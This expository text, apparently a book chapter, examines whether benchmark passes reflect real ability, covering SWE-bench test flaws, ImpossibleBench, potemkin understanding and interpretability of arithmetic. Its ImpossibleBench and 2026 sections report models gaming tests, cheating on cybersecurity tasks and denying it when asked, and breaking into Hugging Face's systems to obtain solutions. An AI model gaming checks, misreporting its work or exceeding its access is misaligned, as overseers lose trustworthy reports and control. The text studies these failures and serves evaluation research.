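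Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, found 345 wrong fixes that had counted as passing, 169 in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in the smaller SWE-bench Lite. In one task, a plotting library had to handle missing data. The only test had gaps in both the x and y values, so a fix passed even though it crashed when only the x values had gaps. Some other wrong fixes counted as passing because the benchmark's software misread the test results. Correcting these errors changed 11 rankings on the Verified leaderboard and 18 on the Lite one.

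### Mutation testing

Adding tests to catch the wrong fixes that models happen to have submitted says little about the next model's fixes. Mutation testing rates the tests themselves. A tester makes many small, deliberate changes to a correct program and counts how many of the resulting programs, called mutants, fail at least one test:

mutation score = mutants that fail a test / mutants that really behave differently from the original

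For the calendar function, five mutants might do as follows:

| Change to the correct function | Tests for 2023 and 2024 | Tests for 1900 and 2000 added |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer 28 | caught | caught |
| Replace "and" with "or" in the condition | caught | caught |
| Make every fourth year a leap year | missed | caught |
| Make no year divisible by 100 a leap year | missed | caught |
| Check divisibility by 200 instead of 400 | missed | missed |

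The developer's two tests catch two of the five mutants, a mutation score of 40 per cent. The two extra tests raise the score to 80 per cent, and a test for 1800 would catch the last mutant. Adding ten tests for years like 2023 and 2024 instead would have left the score at 40 per cent. The score therefore estimates how well a set of test items excludes rival rules, but only the rules that somebody has thought to create.

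The formula leaves out some mutants because they always give the right answer. Suppose a sixth mutant checks divisibility by 16 instead of 400. A year divisible by 100 is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400, so this function is right for every year. Its rule is unintended, but no test of its answers could or should reject it. In a large program, it can be hard to tell whether a mutant is harmless in this way.

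Li and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified by altering the developers' fixes. In 77 per cent of the tasks, at least one altered fix passed all the tests. One task concerned Django, a set of tools for building websites, and required changing the format of one function's output. A second function reads that output, so the developer changed both. An AI agent called Trae changed only the first and passed, because no test used the second.

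The 77 per cent figure measures gaps in the tests, not how often models' programs pass because of them. Similarly, a partial-input baseline shows that a cue exists, but not that a model uses it. When Li and colleagues added 1,014 tests to close gaps of this kind in the test suites, the scores of the ten best agents fell by 4.2 to 9.0 per cent.

Yu and colleagues found a larger effect in *SWE-ABS*. They used GPT-5 to write extra tests and plausible but wrong fixes for the tests to catch, then regraded 11,041 fixes from the 30 best agents on the leaderboard that had passed the original tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8 per cent. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent, dropping it to fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank. In a sample of 100 rejected fixes, 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete.

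Some of this fall depends on what counts as wrong. A manual check found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developer's fix. Yu and colleagues repaired those tests, but if we leave out the 53 tasks, the share of rejected fixes drops to 15.2 per cent. Their main example is also debatable. The issue was a request for a new way to pass a database password to another program, and 25 fixes failed because they could not handle a password stored as a number. The developer's fix could, but this was not part of the request as *SWE-ABS* summarises it.

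### Asking the maintainers

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used human reviewers instead of more tests for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 fixes by AI models without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. It did this because they accepted only 68 per cent of the human fixes, all of which the projects had adopted. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the automatic marking.

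The maintainers' reasons for rejecting fixes included failure to solve the issue, breaking other code, and untidy code that ignored the project's conventions. Whether untidiness should count depends on the construct. If SWE-bench is meant to measure the ability to write code that a project would accept, its tests cover too little of that ability, a problem Messick called construct underrepresentation. If it is meant to measure the ability to remove a fault, style should not count, and METR's gap is too wide because it includes rejections for style.

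METR does not treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because the models had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR also thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the figures may not hold for current models.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

A test can also be too strict. One SWE-bench Verified task is to make type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds) appear in diagrams. The developer's fix included a new function called get_annotation, and the tests load that function by name. The issue doesn't mention the name, so a model could solve the problem and still fail. In another task, the developer had fixed three issues at once. The benchmark shows the model only one of them but tests for all three.

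OpenAI found these cases when it audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They concluded that 59.4 per cent had serious faults: 35.5 per cent had tests that were too narrow, like the one for get_annotation, 18.8 per cent tested for things the issue did not mention, and 5.1 per cent had other problems. Because OpenAI picked tasks that were hard for o3, the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. However, the 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier put the share of faulty tasks at 5 to 10 per cent. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

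In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests and contamination. All the models it examined, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the developer's fix or the exact wording of the issue for some tasks.

The two problems make each other worse. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting with a particular name that the issue did not specify, and in its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the name from the release notes for a later version of the software. A skilled programmer who has never seen the project will probably fail a task like that, but a model that remembers the project can pass, so the task measures memory better than it measures programming.

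OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken too. Some have tests that are too strict, and others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the benchmark for its models' failures, but it also reported lenient tests and contamination, which inflate its models' scores.

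These faults are opposites, so adding tests alone does not fix them. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct fixes were written differently from the developer's, and some changed a different part of the program. A test that requires the developer's approach would fail such fixes. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) therefore collects both correct and incorrect fixes for each issue and rates a set of tests by how well it distinguishes between them. A mutation score alone would not reveal this problem, because a test that rejected everything except the developer's exact code would catch every mutant.

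### ImpossibleBench

A model that writes code treating every fourth year as a leap year may have omitted the exceptions by mistake. Some models instead write whatever passes the tests, even when their input contains good evidence that the result is wrong. An ordinary benchmark can't easily distinguish these two cases. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does so by making the tests contradict the written task, so that a model can't pass by doing what the task asks.

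They altered tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, in two ways. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected answer in a single test. If a function should turn 2 into 4, the altered test might pass only if it returned 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added the contradictory one, so the function would have to turn 2 into both 4 and 5. For the SWE-bench tasks, they confirmed that both the developer's own fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests.

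The models could see the tests and had up to ten attempts. They were instructed to follow the written task, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so the ideal score was zero. In the odds formula for test scores, this means P(pass | I) is zero, so a single pass rules out the intended way of working.

GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. A programmer who finds one test at odds with a description might reasonably suspect that the description is out of date, though GPT-5 had instructions to the contrary. The 54 per cent is stronger evidence of passing tests without solving the task, because a programmer could not mistake two contradictory tests for a correction. GPT-5 passed only 2.9 per cent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, so the behaviour depends heavily on the kind of task.

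It also depended on the conditions:

| Change in conditions | Model and tasks | Passes before | Passes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter instructions | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5, conflicting SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| An option to stop and ask for a person | o3, conflicting SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

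The option to stop made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests cut passes on the impossible tasks to nearly zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, possible tasks. The 76 per cent measures how often GPT-5 cheated when it could see the tests and had no honest way to pass them. Since the real SWE-bench hides its tests, the figure does not indicate how many ordinary SWE-bench passes are illegitimate.

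### Gamed benchmarks in 2026

In 2026 several organisations reported similar behaviour by models on solvable benchmarks. Researchers usually call this reward hacking, which *OWE-Bench* (2026) defines as pursuing the measured score without doing the intended engineering work. In May, the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, found that all four AI agent benchmarks it used could be gamed to some degree.

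The clearest figures on how much cheating can distort a score come from cybersecurity. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 tasks. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating, so the rate of legitimate passes was only 26.1 per cent. Telling the models to solve the tasks legitimately did not stop the cheating. The harshest warnings reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five of the leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it when asked. Asking a model how it got its answer is therefore not a reliable check here.

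In the most serious case, OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test on a cybersecurity benchmark, apparently to get the solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two independent research firms published their investigations in August.

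In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models coding problems they had not seen before, in a setting that contained no answers to find. Nearly every model still tried to find the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest problems. GPT-5 Nano likewise listed more trains when the puzzles got harder. Gui argues that the models learned this in training environments where the answers were accessible. The experiment with two verifiers for the train puzzles makes this explanation plausible but does not confirm it.

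Developers have begun to look beyond the test results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a second model examines each passing solution and cancels the reward if it finds cheating. Other checks look for gaps in the tests and for hidden tests that demand more than the task does. *OWE-Bench* had language models read every attempt and people check each finding. It counted an attempt as gaming only if the model's actions showed that it meant to game the tests. It did not require the model to state this intent in its reasoning, because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they reveal. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December on research that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

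## Concepts that models define correctly and then misapply

A developer who writes only two tests for a leap-year function is guessing which mistakes are likely. Examiners rely on similar knowledge about the mistakes students are likely to make. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a short exam can show that a person understands a concept only because people misunderstand it in a limited number of ways. Benny's rule for adding decimals is one such misunderstanding.

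Language models may misunderstand concepts in ways that no student does, and an exam written for students might miss these misunderstandings. For instance, GPT-4o clearly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then wrote lines that did not rhyme. When asked whether they rhymed, it seemed to recognise that they did not.

### Keystone sets

The formal version starts with all the pieces of text that bear on a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation f of the concept gives each piece of text x the value 1 if x is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and let F_h be the set of all interpretations that people might have, including f*. A set of questions K is a keystone set if

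for every f in F_h, if f(x) = f*(x) for all x in K, then f = f*

and K contains no question that it could do without. In other words, every human misunderstanding gets at least one question in K wrong.

Suppose a teacher defines a haiku as a poem with three lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables, and knows from experience that pupils misunderstand this in only three ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, some accept any three lines, and some accept any poem with 17 syllables. The teacher shows the class poems and asks whether each is a haiku:

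| Poem | Correct answer | "5-8-5" | "Any three lines" | "Any 17 syllables" | "5, 5 and 7 in any order" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 6-5-6 | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| 7-5-5 | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

The first two poems form a keystone set, though neither would be enough alone. A pupil who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 wrongly rejects the 5-7-5 poem, and pupils with either of the other misunderstandings wrongly accept the 6-5-6 poem.

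The last column shows a rule that nobody in the class holds. A model that used it would get both questions right but would wrongly accept the 7-5-5 poem. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of legend, and call each case the model gets wrong a potemkin. Replacing the 6-5-6 poem with the 7-5-5 one would expose this rule and the other three, but the teacher had no reason to choose that poem.

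A keystone set for people is also valid for models if F_l, the set of interpretations that models might have, equals F_h, the corresponding set for people. This condition is stricter than necessary. The exam would still work if a model had a misunderstanding unknown among people, provided that the model got at least one question wrong because of it. A model with potemkin understanding that gets 95 per cent on one sample of exam questions should still get about 95 per cent on another sample of the same kind, so its score is meaningful. But the score is doubtful evidence that the model can use the concept outside the exam.

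### Defining and using 32 concepts

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, nine game theory concepts and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They treated a correct definition as the keystone because we trust that someone who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined every concept, and 94.2 per cent of the definitions were correct.

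The models then had to use the concepts in three tasks. In the classification task, they judged whether an example fitted the concept. The examples of biases came from 40 Reddit posts, labelled by psychologists, in which people asked whether they were overreacting. In the generation task, the models wrote examples under extra conditions, such as including dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

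The table shows the percentage of wrong answers on concepts that a model had defined correctly, averaged over the seven models. Guessing would get 50 per cent of the classification answers wrong.

| | Classify | Generate | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All concepts | 27% | 40% | 40% |

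Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best overall, getting 23 to 29 per cent wrong depending on the task, and Qwen2-VL did worst, getting 33 to 62 per cent wrong. The overall figure for editing mostly reflects game theory, because 630 of the 791 edits were in game theory.

In one example from *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must add up to more than the third. But when asked for a length that would complete a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it gave one that would not. Any length between 5 and 9 would have worked.

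A definition alone may be too weak a keystone. A teacher, for example, might also want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore simulated longer keystone sets, which required as many as four correct classifications as well as the definition. They counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classifications right. The proportion of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with the longest set. But ten out of ten is a demanding standard, since someone who got each question right 90 per cent of the time would meet it only about 35 per cent of the time.

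### Models that mark their own answers

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or no consistent idea at all. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a new conversation, whether its own items fit the concept. If a model's misunderstanding is consistent, its answers should match its original labels even when those labels are wrong.

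GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32 per cent of the time. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so about half the time, no better than chance. But o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, contradicted themselves only about 2 per cent of the time. DeepSeek-R1 still got 52 per cent of the edits wrong, so incoherence cannot explain most of its failures. It may have misunderstood some concepts consistently, or it may have written easy examples when free to choose its own.

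Self-marking also gave Mancoridis and colleagues a way to look for potemkins without human graders. It works as follows:

1. The model answers a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects.
2. If the answer is right, the model writes five new questions on the same concept.
3. The model answers each new question, and also writes a version of the answer with a subtle error in it.
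4. In a new conversation, the model marks an answer as correct or incorrect. It should accept the original answers and reject the altered ones.

In one example, a model correctly answered a question about second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather was the brother of another person's mother's grandfather. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong.

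On average, the models' marks differed from the expected ones 31 per cent of the time. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the mark must be wrong, and both are mistakes about the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call their rate a lower bound because it doesn't count the mistake when a model accepts its own wrong answer.

This reasoning works better for the original answers than for the altered ones. If the model tries to plant an error but leaves the answer correct, the method wrongly counts it as a failure when the model marks that answer correct. The model was also instructed to accept an answer only if all its reasoning was correct, so it could reject a right answer over a small slip. The 31 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how often something went wrong, but not a strict minimum for how often the models misunderstood a concept.

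### What the failure rates include

The published rates look higher than these percentages because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled them for tasks with two possible answers, so that guessing scores 1. Classification therefore appears as 0.55 and the automatic lower bound as 0.62. *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this inflates the numbers. The doubling has a reasonable purpose, since getting 27 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong is more than half the error rate of guessing. The doubled rate equals one minus Cohen's kappa when chance accuracy is 50 per cent. But Mancoridis and colleagues also describe it as the percentage of questions answered incorrectly, so readers may take 0.55 to mean 55 per cent. The post mistakenly halves the rates for generation and editing too, although these were never doubled, and so gives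 20 per cent for each instead of 40.

A more serious problem is that the tasks require more than understanding the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a three-by-three table of payoffs with no repeated numbers and an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (ones in which no player can gain without another losing). Someone who understood Pareto optimality could still make a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 got about 9 per cent of the game theory classifications wrong but failed 63 per cent of the generation tasks, which suggests that it often failed because the examples were hard to construct. Haiku and rhyme tasks also require a model that processes text to work out how words sound.

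Classification has fewer of these demands, so its 27 per cent is better evidence of misunderstanding, though some of the right answers are debatable. Three psychologists judged whether each Reddit poster showed a particular bias, and the majority view became the label. If they split, a model that agreed with the minority would be marked wrong. The models did worst on these classifications but did well when writing examples of the same biases, so disagreement over the labels may account for some of the errors.

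### People who have the definition and can't use it

Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes they thought no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not test people on the same tasks. The LessWrong post objects that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them, and there is evidence for this gap.

Zamary, Rawson and Dunlosky (2016), in *How accurately can students evaluate the quality of self-generated examples*, had students make up examples of social psychology concepts and then judge the quality of those examples. The students were overconfident, especially about examples that were completely wrong, and remained overconfident even when shown the definition. When 131 university students in Germany did a similar exercise with each definition in view, graders gave full credit to only 17 per cent of their examples and no credit to 29 per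 cent.

Mathematics students have similar trouble. *Surprises from mathematics education research* (Asghari, 2026) reviews a 2004 study in which Edwards and Ward interviewed eight students taking a course on group theory, a branch of abstract algebra. The students could see the written definitions while deciding whether particular objects satisfied them. Some multiplied two sets as if expanding brackets in school algebra, or combined the sets, instead of applying the unfamiliar definition of set multiplication.

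These students were mostly meeting new concepts, and reading a definition is easier than producing one from memory, so their error rates can't be compared directly with the models'. But their errors do cast doubt on using definitions as keystones. If some people can define a concept without being able to use it, a definition is not a keystone. A model that fails in the same way would then have a misunderstanding that asking for a definition doesn't detect, rather than potemkin understanding as the paper defines it. The formal argument still holds because it doesn't depend on definitions, but it needs separate evidence that models and people misunderstand things differently.

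### Whether models make students' mistakes

Physics teachers have tests whose wrong options reflect students' misunderstandings. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) gave three models a then-unpublished test of this kind, with 21 questions on relative motion. Each model answered every question 30 times. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 89 per cent and GPT-5.2 73 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for 267 first-year physics students.

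The models made different mistakes from the students. In one question, a boat passes a bridge as a drone flies straight across the river, and students must say how fast the drone moves as seen from the boat. About 84 per cent of students correctly said that it moves faster than when seen from the bridge. GPT-5.2 said all 30 times that there was not enough information. On each of the five questions that GPT-5.2 got wrong more often than right, its most common wrong answer differed from the students'.

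However, most of the errors came from misreading the drawings. GPT-5.2 misjudged the drone's direction and then applied the correct physics to that misreading. The errors also lowered the models' scores, so the test detected them. They show that models can go wrong in ways that students seldom do, which makes potemkin understanding possible, but they are not examples of it.

Other evidence points to more overlap between models' mistakes and students'. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) found that when models chose a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, it was the students' most common wrong answer 51 to 59 per cent of the time. With three wrong options, chance would give 33 per cent. An exam designed for students should therefore catch some of the ways models misunderstand a concept, but it may not catch them all.

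### The gap in later models

The seven models in the define-and-use experiments are now old, so their failure rates cannot be assumed to hold for current models. Work on other tasks suggests that the gap between knowing and applying has not disappeared. *CORE* (2025) found that models could usually recite the mathematical concept needed for a problem they had failed to solve. *KLEAR* (2026), a Korean benchmark, compared questions that need the same knowledge but make it increasingly hard to apply. Supplying the knowledge raised all but one of the models to at least 83 per cent at the middle level. At the highest level, scores with the knowledge supplied ranged from 62.7 per cent for the worst model to 94.3 per cent for the best.

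Some of the gap may also be easy to close. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compared how well models answered direct questions about what characters know or believe with how well they applied that information. The gap varied by model and benchmark, and either worked examples in the prompt or further training partly closed it. This improvement does not show that the models already had the ability, because the examples or training may have taught them something new.

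## Addition and planetary orbits: right predictions from other computations

Researchers found the misapplied concepts because the models got some of the follow-up tasks wrong. When every answer is right, asking more questions may not reveal how a model produced them. But researchers can also record a neural network's internal activity while it produces an answer, and change that activity to see how the answer is affected.

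### Two paths to 95

Researchers at Anthropic did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, added 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A single artificial neuron in such a model often serves several unrelated purposes, which makes it hard to interpret. The researchers therefore trained a replacement model to imitate the neurons' output using simpler units called features. One feature might respond to numbers ending in 9, for example. They traced which features contributed to the answer, then checked the result by altering those features in the original model.

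The model turned out to handle the size of the sum and its last digit separately:

1. One path works with rough sizes. It combines "about 36" with "about 60" and gives a sum near 92.
2. Another path works only with last digits. It combines a 6 with a 9 and gives a sum ending in 5.
3. The results then combine. Of the numbers ending in 5, the nearest to 92 is 95.

A third, medium-precision path also helps estimate the size of the sum. None of these steps uses the school method of carrying a 1 from the ones to the tens. The estimate of 92 takes the place of the carry, because 92 is closer to 95 than to 85.

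This may sound like educated guessing, but it can be an exact method. Let s be the true sum and m the estimate. If the last digit is right and

| m − s | < 5

then s is the only whole number with that last digit less than 5 away from m, since any other is at least 10 away from s. A network whose estimates were always that close would never get a sum wrong. An estimate of 89 would be too far off, and would lead to 85. Longer numbers make this harder, because the estimate still has to be within 5 of a sum that may run into the thousands, unless further paths fix more of the digits.

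When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the same tens digit. When they suppressed those for the final 9, it output 91, although 6 and 6 would make 92. They advise against reading much into such numbers. The 98 doesn't separate the two methods, because a model that carried would also turn 9 + 9 into an 8 and a carried 1. The stronger evidence is that the "near 92" features stayed mostly intact when the last-digit features did not. A better test would replace 6 + 9 with a sum that needs no carrying, such as 1 + 2. The school method would then give 83, and the two paths should give 93.

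The model also uses the last-digit path on text that doesn't look like a sum. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found the same "6 + 9" feature active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they swapped in the feature for 9 + 9, the model's answer changed to 1998.

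Even so, the tracing is incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method also doesn't explain why the model moves information from one part of a text to another. Finding one path doesn't rule out others. When the same model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, it went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but it also used a shortcut straight from Dallas to Austin. The researchers could likewise have missed some carrying in 36 + 59.

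### The explanation the model gave

After the model answered 95, the researchers asked how it got that answer. It described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and 1. The researchers traced the answer in this longer conversation too and found the same features as before, so the explanation did not describe how the model had computed the sum. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process.

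A model that actually carried digits would presumably have given the same explanation, so under the odds formula the explanation barely changes the odds between the two methods. Stated rules are better evidence when they vary with the answers, as o3's did on ConceptARC, where even its wrong grids mostly matched the rules it gave.

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examines whether training can make explanations more faithful. Some studies of this kind have found that models explain their own internals better than other models can. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that this follows from the architecture, since a model already works in its own internal format and another model would have to translate it. A tester can check whether the descriptions are accurate without settling that dispute, but one accurate description is not enough to show introspection.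 *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that correctly calls itself a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) only because its training taught it to. A model that recites the carrying method after every sum would likewise be right whenever it happened to carry.

Asking a model to write out its working may not show how it reached its answer. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) gave models a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit with a carry, and asked for every intermediate step as well as the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but its written steps were also correct in only 24 of those 90. In the other 66, the model can't have reached the sum by carrying out the rule correctly in its written steps. The standard is strict,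 since one miscopied digit makes the whole sequence count as wrong, but a model that depended on its written steps should have got more of the sums wrong.

Barman and colleagues also tested longer numbers, reasoning that someone who has the rule for addition should be able to extend it. They apply Kripke's plus and quus to such failures. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 per cent at five digits to 39 per cent at 35, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82 per cent to zero. A model that has the rule could still do somewhat worse on longer sums, because they offer more chances for error. If Qwen had a constant risk of error per digit, its accuracy at 35 digits, seven times the length, would be 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent, which is not far above the actual 39 per cent. The same calculation gives Llama 25 per cent, so its fall to zero needs another explanation.

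### A bag of heuristics

Anthropic's findings broadly agree with an earlier study of individual neurons. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models on short problems such as 226 − 68. To find which parts mattered, they ran a model on one problem but replaced one part's activity with that same part's activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17. If this made the model less likely to give the right answer, they considered that part important.

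In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. Many responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made the numbers in that range more likely as answers. For 226 − 68, it raised the probability of the correct answer, 158, but also of 157 and 159. The model produces the right answer because several such neurons raise its probability at once. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

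The researchers then switched off all the neurons of one type. On problems to which that type's rule applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model therefore used these rules but did not depend entirely on any one type. On average, more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong than to the ones it got right, so its errors did not come from having too few rules. Together, the rules for those problems supported the correct answer less strongly.

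Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorisation. Llama3-8B's method is indeed not fully reliable, but a collection of simple rules can form an algorithm, as the two paths to 95 could if the estimate were good enough. The 91 per cent also depends on rule types that the researchers chose, and a neuron counted as matching a rule if a little over 60 per cent of the relevant problems overlapped. The researchers acknowledge the risk of imposing human categories on a network. They add that their models process a number such as 226 as a single unit, and that models which process one digit at a time might work differently.

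Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe the computation more like an algorithm. They say a model represents a number partly by its position on several circles, like the hand of a clock. On a ten-hour clock, 36 is at six-tenths of a turn and 59 is at nine-tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which leaves the hand at 5, the last digit of the sum. On a hundred-hour clock, 95 and 85 have different positions. Ameisen and colleagues think the features they found look like more and less precise versions of this method, though some, such as one for sums beginning with 9, don't fit it. The two accounts may therefore describe much the same computation at different levels, so whether a network counts as having a bag of heuristics or an algorithm can depend partly on how a researcher describes it.

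How a network adds also depends on how it was trained. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that, when each number was a single unit, their representations varied with the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) found that a small model trained on multiplication in a suitable format learns to represent the carry. According to the paper, this is consistent with the research on large language models, whose training data never forced them to carry systematically.

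### Predicting orbits

Astronomy offers a famous case of good predictions without the deeper rule. In the early seventeenth century, Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses and could predict where the planets would be. Newton later explained the paths by a force between two masses that weakens with the square of the distance:

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

Newton's law also gives information that Kepler's ellipses don't, such as the strength of the force. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned something like Newton's mechanics.

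A transformer trained on ten million simulated solar systems predicted the next positions of the planets and their sun, given only their earlier positions at regular intervals. It was extremely accurate on new systems. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets had stayed put.

Their next test, the inductive bias probe, looks at how a network fills the gaps when it has little to go on. It works as follows:

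1. The researchers invent a quantity that depends only on the Newtonian state of a system, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. They give the network a small set of examples of this quantity and train it further on them.
3. They record its predictions for other systems.
4. They repeat this with 100 invented quantities and check whether systems in similar states tend to get similar predictions.

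A network that organised orbits by their Newtonian state should do well at this for any quantity, but this one did badly. It often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force itself. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of its predictions. Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance:

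| Sample | Force proportional to |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. The second formula only varies between about 0.54 and 1, whatever the mass. Under Newton's law, the force on a planet would be nearly 20,000 times weaker in the simulation's largest orbits than in its smallest.

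The five results show that the network's predictions did not follow Newton's law, but they are weak evidence that it was using any of the formulas the search found. All five samples were drawn at random from the same network's predictions, and the search returns its best formula even when nothing fits well. Vafa and colleagues therefore go too far when they say the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample.

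For comparison, Vafa and colleagues gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that bases each prediction on the two most similar examples. The search then found Newton's law in all five samples, so the test could be passed. But the network had to infer masses and velocities from positions alone, and it may have been impossible to infer a light planet's mass, which hardly affects the planet's own path. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force values from each test orbit in the training examples. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both move noticeably. The probe result was still poor, and the search found a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

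They tried a smaller version on three general-purpose models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them, and had to predict the force for the rest. Most of the results were poor, although these models had been trained on a great deal of text about physics. However, the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, so the test required models to recognise that Newton's law applied as well as to use it.

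### What the probe can miss
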